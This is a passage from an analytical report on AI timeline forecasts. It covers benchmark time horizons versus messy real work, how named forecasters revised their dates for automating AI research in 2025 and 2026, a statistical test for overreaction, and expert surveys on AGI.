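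Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI does part of a job 12 times as fast, and that part used to take 55% of the time, the whole job now takes 45% + 55%/12, or about half the original time. Research also involves waiting for experiments to run, and faster programming doesn't shorten that wait. A forecaster who uses coding uplift to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive therefore should not use the same number for the speedup in AI research.

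### Checkable tasks and messy ones

METR lists several ways its tasks differ from ordinary work. A program scores the answers, which requires a fixed format and leaves little room for judgment. The model does not have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few of the tasks involve a scarce resource, and few penalize a single mistake. Lee points out that in a workplace, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, the goal can change partway through, and people may disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

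Ruthenis and Chollet both observed that models do best where a program can check the answers, and such tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning is much harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take a year to learn whether the choice was right. Benchmarks therefore mostly cover the areas where training works best, so their trends could overstate progress elsewhere even if nobody trained on the test.

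In its original study, METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that models did much worse on the messier ones. Models had improved at a similar rate on both kinds, though, which suggested that the gap was roughly constant. But even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so they were less messy than much real-world work.

The November update also included tasks that need human judges. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks matter for automating AI research, because a researcher has to decide what is worth testing and which arguments are sound. But a result of zero useful designs doesn't establish a trend, and the next generation of models might produce one useful design in ten or none.

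A checkable result does not guarantee that a model will succeed, either. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which improvement is measured by training time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the measure METR used, the expenditure horizon, as the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money.

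Contestants had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 steps, and the agents started from near the end of that sequence. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. It gave each agent up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The estimate of human cost is very uncertain because it relies on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates, and one contest cannot represent all research. But the agents struggled to find ideas that skilled people had not already tried, even though the task had a clear score.

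### Real tasks inside AI companies

The best evidence on ordinary research work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October agents therefore succeeded at about half of the tasks that would take a person roughly three hours, while the comparable task length on METR's tasks was around a working week. Their success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

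Naam puts the most weight on this gap. By his calculation, agents reached 80% reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, even after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Horizons predicted from Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference comes from whose working time is measured. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code may need as little as a tenth of the time, so a ten-hour task by METR's measure could take someone at OpenAI one hour. That could explain a factor of up to ten, which would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

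The table casts doubt on his further claim that the gap is growing. He bases that claim on OpenAI's 80% horizon, which rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But in October the agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. At this success rate, which is below 80%, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as METR's long-run trend.

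Both readings can be correct if reliability depends more on the kind of task than on its length. Suppose a quarter of the tasks are a kind that agents nearly always fail. Then overall success can never get much above 75%, so there is no 80% horizon, no matter how long the other tasks become. Progress on those other tasks would quickly raise the 50% horizon but do little for the 80% one. OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work fit this explanation.

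OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The true gains are larger than the table shows if researchers began to hand over harder tasks, and smaller if they learned which tasks to avoid.

### Whether the gap is closing

To find out, someone would have to give the same messy tasks to successive generations of models, have people judge the results without knowing who produced them, and know how long the tasks take a person. No existing measure meets all these conditions.

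OpenAI's GDPval comes close in one respect, because professionals compare documents made by models with documents made by people in the same occupation. But each task comes with a finished brief and the files attached, so the test leaves out the work of deciding what to do. The company Andon Labs tests longer efforts with Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. A balance can't be converted into human working time, and simulated customers are more predictable than real ones. Andon Labs has also put models in charge of real shops, and in the AI Village a group of agents pursues open-ended goals in public, each with its own computer. These projects are messy enough, but the models, their tools and the amount of human help all change over time, so better results in a given month may have little to do with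 improvements in the models.

Developer trials lose the participants whom AI helps most, and company data depend on which tasks staff choose to delegate. METR found that Anthropic's progress has doubled, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that this finding applies to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure.

The forecast date depends less on the size of the gap between the benchmark and real work than on whether that gap is growing. If real work lags the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, that is five doublings, which delays the forecast by 20 months at four months per doubling. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes, the 80% horizon on real work would take 37 months to reach one month. If that horizon instead doubles every seven months, it would take 65 months, and the gap would widen every year.

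## How named forecasters revised their dates, 2025 to 2026

The same trends lead to different dates under different assumptions, so it helps to look at why particular forecasters changed their dates. Four people published forecasts more than once and explained the changes: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, and Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. All four moved their dates earlier in the first seven months of 2026.

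| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecasts, in order | Main reasons for the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research by the start of 2029 | 25% (early 2025), 15% (August 2025), a little under 30% (April 2026) | Very fast progress failed to appear in 2025, then new models beat his expectations |
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder (median date) | Late 2029 (December 2025), mid-2028 (April 2026), slightly earlier (August 2026) | Time horizons doubled faster than he had assumed, and he lowered the horizon required |
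| Lifland | Automated Coder (median date) | Early 2032 (December 2025), mid-2030 (April 2026), slightly earlier (August 2026) | Time horizons doubled faster than he had assumed |
| Wiblin | Year in which full automation of AI research becomes plausible | 2029 or 2030 (January 2026), 2028 (July 2026) | Useful agents, company revenue and reports of faster research |

### Greenblatt's fall to 15%

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. By full automation he means that a company could fire all its human researchers and slow down by only about 5%. OpenAI had just announced o3, and he recalled in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that he had found the arguments for unusually fast progress in 2025 fairly compelling. Companies might greatly scale up reinforcement learning and get very large training runs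 to work well, which could have produced a model by August with a 50% time horizon of eight hours and nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.

GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon far short of eight hours. In his August post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt calculated that horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer record. Although progress had been faster than the historical trend, he lowered his forecast because he had put considerable weight on even faster progress.

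An example with invented numbers shows how this can be consistent. Suppose he had given the very fast version of 2025 a one-in-four chance, and would have raised his forecast for 2029 to 55% if it had happened. Conservation of expected evidence then requires him to lower it from 25% to 15% if it did not happen, since 0.25 × 55% + 0.75 × 15% = 25%.

He also worked through the steps that automation by 2029 would require. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days, which would put 80% reliability on month-long tasks four years away. Reaching that level by the start of 2028 would take a doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. AI would then have to automate research engineering, which he thought would probably take more than a year, and then the rest of AI research, which might take another three to 18 months. Even if these later steps had a 50% chance of being finished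 within 2028, this route would account for only 12.5 percentage points of his 15% forecast. He thought their chance was lower than 50%, so much of the 15% must have come from breakthroughs that depart from the trend.

His forecast for 2033 fell less, from 50% to 45%. Half of the ten percentage points he took from the years before 2029 therefore moved to the next four years, and half to later dates or never. He saw a reasonable case for raising the 2033 figure instead, because a trend that had continued at a good pace for another year was less likely to level off soon. But he judged that the lack of a burst of fast progress mattered more.

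One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single model, since OpenAI might have designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run, or to avoid alarming the public, while it continued work on something better. The objection is only partly fair, because Greenblatt relied on a year of measurements and not just on GPT-5. Another reader, commenting on a copy of the Redwood Research post, had moved towards earlier dates over the same months, reasoning that a modest OpenAI release would encourage rivals and investors to try to take the lead.

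A commenter replying to Greenblatt's earlier note gave a better reason for caution. In 2020, someone might have predicted that companies would soon turn language models into mass-market chatbots. By mid-2022 this had not happened, and some people wondered whether the technology had stalled. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. The absence of an expected advance by a certain month is weaker evidence if the advance might just be late. The commenter still agreed with Greenblatt that very early dates had become less likely.

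### His rise to nearly 30%

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both did better than Greenblatt expected at the end of 2025. He saw little reason to change his forecast, since some models will always beat expectations. Then Claude Opus 4.6 also did better than he expected. By April 2026, he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, as he explained for Redwood Research.

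He had also seen AI systems complete software projects that would take people months or years. In one well-known case, Claude wrote a C compiler almost entirely by itself. These projects are easy and cheap to check, and they need few new ideas. An agent can write a set of tests, run its program against them, fix what fails and repeat for as long as the budget allows. It can make many bad decisions and still recover, because the tests expose most of them.

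Greenblatt had underestimated how much models benefit from being able to check their answers. He had expected their 50% time horizon on tasks that allow this to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times. Checking helps both when companies train a model and when the model does the work.

His own experiments show how uneven the resulting ability is. He gave AI agents with general-purpose scaffolding two software projects that might take a person three to 30 years. He estimated that the agents did three to 12 months of useful work, though the code was poor and he had to nudge them to continue. When he asked agents to improve something in AI research that people had already optimized well, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They chose poor ideas, spent most of their time on small adjustments, and wasted computing power.

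Most AI research resembles the second project more than the first. Experiments are expensive, and researchers need judgment to choose and interpret them. Greenblatt thought this judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to work as an agent. Success on easily checked software still moved his forecast a lot, for several reasons. He had not expected any AI system to do such work yet, so he had probably underestimated models in general. On these tasks, each doubling of the horizon seemed to take less time than the last, which made him think the same could happen elsewhere. Very cheap software would also speed up some parts of research, such as building tools and optimizing experiments.

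The first two reasons assume that AI performance on easily checked software tasks predicts performance on other work, which sceptics doubt. The third does not, but Greenblatt expected research to soon hit some other limit. His evidence for automated programming is much stronger than his evidence for automated research, and a forecaster who expects the first to arrive well before the second could accept all his observations and revise their forecast much less.

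Only part of the revision came directly from measured trends. A commenter on the AI Futures Project update of the same month calculated that the recent 125-day doubling time would bring 80% reliability on month-long tasks forward by about six months, to February 2029, while Greenblatt's median for automating AI research had moved about two years. The reply was that he now expected AI to speed up research more, and doubling times to start shrinking sooner. By this rough calculation, about three quarters of the change came from his view of how the trend would continue.

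The figure of "a little under 30%" also needs qualification. Greenblatt gave 30% to a slightly weaker milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020. For full automation he gave "perhaps 26%", barely above the 25% he had started with 15 months earlier, although he had much more evidence for the later estimate.

### A revision announced in advance

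Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos Preview made its technical staff about four times as productive. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted that the model was as useful as having everyone work at four times their normal speed. His own estimate was about 1.55x. If he came to believe the higher figure, his median for an Automated Coder would fall from four years away to about 1.3 years.

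He estimates that if staff worked four times as fast, research would go only a little over twice as fast (4^0.55), because they would still have to share the same computing power for experiments. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. This acceleration would change his forecast, but most of the change would come from concluding that models already that useful were much closer to an Automated Coder than he had thought.

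METR's later assessment of Anthropic, taken at face value, implies that AI assistance alone had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, close to what Greenblatt had associated with a fourfold speedup. He had said this kind of result would matter, but it should change his forecast less in autumn than it would have in April, because he expected models to improve in the meantime. METR's estimate also has a wide margin of error. Greenblatt has also called GPT-6 Astra's apparent ability to solve hard mathematics problems without written reasoning a massive jump, in a comment that raised a safety concern and gave no new probability.

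### Kokotajlo and Lifland in April

Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project update of April 2026, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update gives four reasons, of different kinds:

- The group added results for new models, namely Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- It switched to METR's revised task set, on which horizons had grown faster than on the old one.
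- Both men shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. They based this on the first two changes and on further analysis of older results.
- Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The group did not publish how much each change contributed, but assuming steady exponential growth gives a rough estimate. Starting from an 80% horizon of three hours, a horizon of three working years is about 11 doublings away. Shortening each doubling from 5.5 months to 4 saves about 16 months, and lowering the requirement to one year saves another six. Lifland had put the requirement at 125 years, which is about 16 doublings away. Shortening each of those by a month also saves about 16 months, close to how far his median moved. The group's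 model lets doublings speed up, so it does not reproduce these numbers exactly, but the shorter doubling time probably accounts for most of both revisions.

These revisions were only partly due to new scores. They were also due to METR's switch to a better set of tasks, which changed the apparent growth in ability across existing models. The switch is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it isn't evidence that AI has improved.

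Kokotajlo's lower requirement is harder to assess because he uses Claude Opus 4.6 as evidence twice. He takes its high score as support for a shorter doubling time, and he also gives the model as his reason for lowering the requirement. This is legitimate if the model proved more useful than he would have expected from its time horizon, since a shorter horizon would then be enough. If he was impressed mainly by the horizon itself, he counted the same evidence twice.

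Researchers at AI companies whom the group respected still predicted automation sooner than the model did. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave these predictions only a little weight, which they justified by conservation of expected evidence. If nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been strong evidence against one arriving by then, so the fact that some people do expect it must be slight evidence in favour.

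### An earlier delay, and what the public saw

The April dates fell between the group's original dates and those of December, as a commenter on the AI Futures Project update observed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the pace of the group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. By the end of 2025, their dates had moved later.

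Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to correct confusion caused by news stories about the December dates. Among other changes, their website began to show the model with Kokotajlo's settings instead of Lifland's. Anyone who had compared *AI 2027* with the earlier version of the site was partly comparing one man's forecast with the other's. Their forecasts differed by a little over two years in December, so a reader could have seen a long delay that neither man had announced.

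### Slightly earlier in August

In April, commenters asked the AI Futures Project what would change its forecasts next. The group named three things: clear evidence that time horizons were growing superexponentially on real projects lasting weeks or more, a reliable trend in how much AI speeds up programmers, and revenue from AI coding approaching the combined income of all software engineers. By August, the group had added speedup and revenue to its model, and its dates had moved only slightly earlier.

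This result is less dramatic than April's but in some ways more useful, because the new methods led to about the same dates as time horizons did. Kokotajlo set his median one month earlier than the model's. The group also chose to assume no deliberate slowdown, which would tend to make its dates earlier even without new evidence.

The forecasters trusted the model to different degrees. Lifland moved his dates later than its output to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to his earlier model, which put a slightly stronger milestone than an Automated Coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. Brendan Halstead, the third author, thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and he reduced these to 60%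 and 80%.

The group moved its dates earlier again in autumn, after METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, reported an acceleration that Kokotajlo had considered very unlikely. Such an unlikely observation can justify a large revision, but how far the forecast should move depends on how much more likely the observation was if an Automated Coder was close than if it was not.

### Wiblin's review of the evidence

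In January 2026, Rob Wiblin wrote a piece explaining why people who follow AI had moved their AGI dates later. He says it may have been the worst-timed thing he ever published, because opinion reversed as he was finishing it. Six months later, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), he sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him.

| Evidence | Effect on his date |
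|---|---|
| Very useful AI agents arrived about a year before he expected | Earlier |
| AI companies' revenue grew faster than almost anyone had predicted | Earlier |
| Anthropic reported that AI was significantly speeding up its research | Earlier |
| Claude Mythos Preview was about three months ahead of the trend | Earlier |
| Long reasoning turned out to cost less than he had thought | Earlier |
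| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture | Unclear |
| METR's time horizons kept doubling every four months | None |
| AI remained bad at messy real-world work | Later |

METR's trend did not change Wiblin's forecast, because he had expected it to continue. The mathematics result was impressive but hard to interpret. OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried, and the model had succeeded by working methodically through known techniques. Wiblin would have been more impressed by a sudden new way of seeing the problem, which companies do not directly train models to produce.

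The point about cost reversed his January argument that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models reason for longer, which would eventually make them more expensive than people. A later Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks found that models' costs had stayed at about 3% of human costs. The models were reasoning for much longer, but mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks.

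The messy work included two real businesses that Andon Labs had put under AI management. A café in Stockholm started with $18,000 in the bank and had $2,000 left after two months. A shop in San Francisco went from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of rent. Wiblin counted it as a partial success that both stayed open, and he noted that many cafés run by people fail too. But the AI manager in San Francisco gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Wiblin would change his forecast substantially if businesses like these began to compete successfully with human managers.

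On balance, he moved his date about one year earlier. In January, full automation of AI research in 2027 would have shocked him, 2028 was imaginable, and 2029 or 2030 was plausible. In July, 2026 would have shocked him, 2027 was imaginable, and 2028 was plausible. He still saw a real chance that full automation would take until the mid-2030s, partly because AI companies probably won't be able to expand their computing power as quickly after 2030.

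Counting Wiblin's reasons as five against one would overstate his case. Better coding agents could explain the useful agents, much of the revenue and Anthropic's faster research, so these are closer to one surprise than three. A one-year change seems moderate for a list like this, and he may have allowed for the overlap. He also uses verbal categories instead of probabilities, which are easy to understand but impossible to score.

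Wiblin doubted that the jump with Mythos marked a lasting acceleration, because Anthropic's next model seemed to return to the old rate of progress. This suggested that the company had simply trained an unusually large model early. He warned that this interpretation rested on two data points and that renewed acceleration would be important. METR later found such acceleration when it included Anthropic's newer unreleased models, which weakens one of his reasons for restraint.

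### What the sceptics changed

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, changed his view most abruptly. Wiblin reports that in October 2025 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" and thought it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, and compared the new tools to a powerful alien technology.

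This is strong testimony about programming from someone who had recently held the opposite view, but it contains no date for AGI. Someone can find coding agents astonishing and still expect AI to take a decade to handle most other work. The messy tasks that led Wiblin to move his date later are a reason to expect that.

By 2026 François Chollet no longer held that AI models only retrieve stored programs. He credited reasoning models with some ability to handle new problems, but still expected AGI to need new ideas. This was a significant concession, but it did not necessarily change his date much, because he may already have expected those ideas to arrive soon.

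Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have kept their central claim that the field took a wrong turn when it built everything on language models. Because this claim is about the route to AGI, a product's success or failure does not settle it, and it is hard to predict how they would revise their views after a particular benchmark result. Readers could learn more from them if they gave probabilities that language models will still be unable to do specific tasks in a given year.

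Like the sceptics, Anthropic kept roughly the same forecast between March and September 2025. In March it told the US government that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, confirmed in September that this was still roughly its view, as Greenblatt noted for Redwood Research. Greenblatt had moved his own forecast to a later date in August.

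### A test for overreaction

Greenblatt's forecast fell by 10 points and then rose by 11 to 15 points, which might look like overreaction to the latest model. In 2021, the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test for such overreaction that compares how much a probability moves with how much uncertainty the movement removes.

They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the two quantities are equal on average:

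average sum of squared changes = average fall in p(1 − p)

This follows from conservation of expected evidence. If a probability p changes by d, the new uncertainty is:

p(1 − p) + (1 − 2p)d − d²

A rational forecaster's expected change is zero, so the middle term averages zero. Uncertainty therefore falls, on average, by the mean of d².

The earlier benchmark example follows this rule. The forecaster started at 50%, with a 40% chance of moving to 75% and a 60% chance of moving to 33%. The average squared change is 0.4 × 0.0625 + 0.6 × 0.0278, or about 0.042. Average uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.25 to 0.208.

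A forecaster who overreacts will show more movement than the fall in uncertainty, and one who underreacts will show less. If a forecaster goes from 40% to 45% and back to 40% for no good reason, the squared changes add up to 0.005 but uncertainty is unchanged.

Greenblatt's probability fell by 0.10 and then rose by 0.15, if the last figure is 30%. His movement, the sum of the squared changes, was 0.01 + 0.0225, or about 0.03. His uncertainty rose by about 0.02, from 0.1875 to 0.21, when it should on average have fallen.

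| Final forecast used | Movement | Rise in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the weaker milestone) | 0.033 | 0.023 | 0.055 |
| 26% (full automation) | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

The excess is the movement plus the rise in uncertainty, and it should average zero. His excess is positive in both cases, but it is half as large when measured with the milestone that matches his earlier forecasts.

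### Why one series proves nothing

The equality holds only on average. The formula above can be rearranged to show that a change of d from a probability of p contributes an excess of (1 − 2p)d. When p is below 50%, a rise therefore adds to the excess and a fall reduces it. Greenblatt's drop to 15% contributed −0.05, and his rise to 30% contributed +0.105. The test found an excess because his probability ended higher than it began and the rise started from a lower level than the fall, and neither fact shows that he made a mistake.

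If a perfectly rational forecaster at 25% learns something that was equally likely to move them to 50% or to 0%, their excess will be +0.125 if they move to 50% and −0.125 if they move to 0%. Both are more than twice the size of Greenblatt's excess.

His series is also unfinished. If AI has not fully automated AI research by the start of 2029, his probability will go to zero. If we use the 30% figure and assume no changes before then, his total movement would be 0.12, which is too little compared with the 0.19 of uncertainty he started with. If automation does arrive by then, his total movement would be 0.52, which is far too much.

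Uncertainty can also rise for good reasons. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make the group less uncertain about when an Automated Coder will arrive. The group replied that its uncertainty should fall on average, or else something was wrong with the forecasts, but could easily rise in a particular year. For example, if the milestone began to look further away, the forecast would have to cover a wider range of later years.

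A larger sample could be much more informative. Suppose the excess in a typical series varies by about 0.125 in either direction, as in the example of the rational forecaster. The average of n independent series would then have a standard error of 0.125/√n. At the usual threshold of two standard errors, it would take about 20 series to distinguish an average excess of 0.055 from zero, and over 80 to distinguish an excess of 0.027.

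Twenty people forecasting AGI would not be enough for this test, because their forecasts are not independent. They all saw GPT-5 disappoint people in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 impress people a few months later. If most of them started below 50% and ended higher, nearly all would show excess movement, even if all were rational. A useful sample would need questions on different subjects, including some about events that came to seem less likely over time, with probabilities recorded at regular intervals. Even then, the test could not show whether excess movement came from overreacting to news or from estimates that fluctuate without news.

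### Whether reversals are a fault

One defence of Greenblatt's reversal is that an honest forecaster's changes should be unpredictable, so they will often go one way and then back. If he could have known in August 2025 that his next change would probably be a large rise, he should have raised his forecast then.

This defence fits his case fairly well, because he had a different reason for each change and other people could check each one. In August he expected horizons to double about every 170 days. He later estimated that they had doubled about every three and a half months in 2025, and two generations of models had performed better than he expected, so staying at 15% would have been stranger than changing his forecast.

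Random changes of mind also produce reversals, so a reversal is not in itself a sign of good forecasting. Greenblatt admitted that his numbers were unstable. In the week before he published the April forecast, he moved his dates moderately later just by thinking more about the question. He still gave precise figures because he suspected that rounding them to the nearest 5% or 10% would make them slightly worse.

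Even this limited test cannot be applied to medians such as Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, because it needs the probability of the same event by the same date each time. A reader of the April update asked the AI Futures Project to publish how its full probability distributions had changed over the years, or just a list of the values. With that list, anyone could calculate how much the probabilities for several fixed dates had moved and whether that movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty.

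## Expert surveys, panels and prediction platforms

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Wiblin explain their revisions in detail, but they are only four people who follow much the same news and discussions. Surveys and forecasting websites collect hundreds or thousands of answers, so they could show whether new results changed opinion more widely. But most respondents give no reasons, so to interpret a change, a reader has to look at whom the organisers asked, when, and how they worded the question.

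### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the longest series of expert surveys. Since 2016 it has asked some researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows when the averaged forecast reaches a 50% probability for each milestone.

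| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016, 21% of the 1,634 researchers contacted replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of them, after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake, and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the last row come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The article also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey.

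The expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years in 2024. Most of the change in the expected date came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when it moved 13 years earlier in about fourteen months. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that period. But AI Impacts also expanded its invitations from authors at two venues to authors at six, so the two surveys sampled somewhat different groups.

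Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the surveys, because their employers publish less and less at these venues. If these researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the surveys' forecast dates are too late, and the error has probably grown with each survey.

A 2019 survey shows how a new sample can hide changes of mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that people who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date for high-level machine intelligence 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. A new group, asked about machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks, gave 2060. Anyone who compared only the new group with the 2016 results would have concluded that opinion was stable.

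Combining surveys by different organisations into one trend is even riskier. In Müller and Bostrom's earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Müller and Bostrom asked different people about an easier milestone, so if their result came first in the table, experts' expected date would seem to move at least a decade later by 2016 and then back again.

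### Tasks, occupations and old answers

Respondents have always given much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. The gap was 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. It should be close to zero, because machines that can do every task can also do the tasks that make up any job. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi asks whether researchers expect AI to surpass people at everything, including AI research, and yet make so little difference for several generations.

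Probably few respondents hold contradictory beliefs about when tasks and occupations will be automated. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked different people about each, receiving 1,714 answers about tasks and 774 about occupations, so the contradiction is between two groups. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, which may have brought to mind the hardest ones to automate. Those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a gap of decades between the forecasts.

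Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked some respondents how likely a milestone was by given years, and asked others for the years by which its probability would reach given levels. Sarma and colleagues put the effect of such framing at 10 to 15 years, two to three times the shift from 2047 to 2042. That shift is still informative because AI Impacts kept its questions nearly the same between surveys, but the year 2042 deserves less trust because it depends heavily on the framing.

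The latest answers, from 2024, were also 21 months old when they were published. AI Impacts had published the 2023 results within about three months, but in October 2025 its *FAQ* still described the 2024 results as coming soon. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, therefore used 2047, from the 2023 survey, as the latest figure.

Portfolio comments that this delay does not make the data less important. That is reasonable for the survey's findings on how worried researchers are, the article's main subject. But the delay matters a great deal for timelines, because the respondents had not seen GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 or any ARC-AGI-3 score. Someone who moved a forecast in September 2026 because researchers now said 2042 would have been relying on opinions that predated this evidence.

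### A median year with a condition

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel every month, so its results are much more recent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as computer scientists, economists and technologists. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Institute asked them for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked what year they would expect this to happen, if it does.

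To count as AGI, a system must outperform 90th-percentile professionals, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be a commercial product that costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The overall probability by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%:

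P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050 | before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

This is the two-branch formula with the second branch equal to zero, because AGI that does not arrive before 2100 cannot arrive by 2050. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so their overall median is around 2057.

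The condition is easily left out when the forecast is summarized. A heading in the Forecasting Research Institute's post gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", and a newspaper that copied it would report a date about seven years earlier than the experts'. A journalist who quoted a footnote in the same post would also get the definition of AGI wrong, because the footnote defines it as AI that exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

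The 40% is approximate, because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. The table shows three invented panelists in two cases. In both cases, the median probability of AGI before 2100 is 80% and the median conditional probability for 2050 is 50%.

| Panelist | Before 2100 | By 2050 if before 2100, case 1 | Overall by 2050, case 1 | By 2050 if before 2100, case 2 | Overall by 2050, case 2 |
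|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 67% | 50% | 48% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 24% | 70% | 56% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 12% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 24% | 50% | 48% |

The median panelist's overall probability is 24% in one case and 48% in the other. The product would be exactly right if the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, with those most confident that AGI will come also giving the highest chance by 2050. People who are confident that AGI will come probably tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is a reasonable estimate. Checking it would require each panelist's answers to both questions.

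These are also forecasts of what the panel will say. A panelist could expect AGI in 2045 but also expect colleagues to argue about it for another five years. The Institute has already had to correct one report that blurred this distinction by presenting answers about a scenario of rapid progress by 2030 as an ordinary probability. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* describes how, after criticism from the forum user titotal, the Institute reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario as the closest match.

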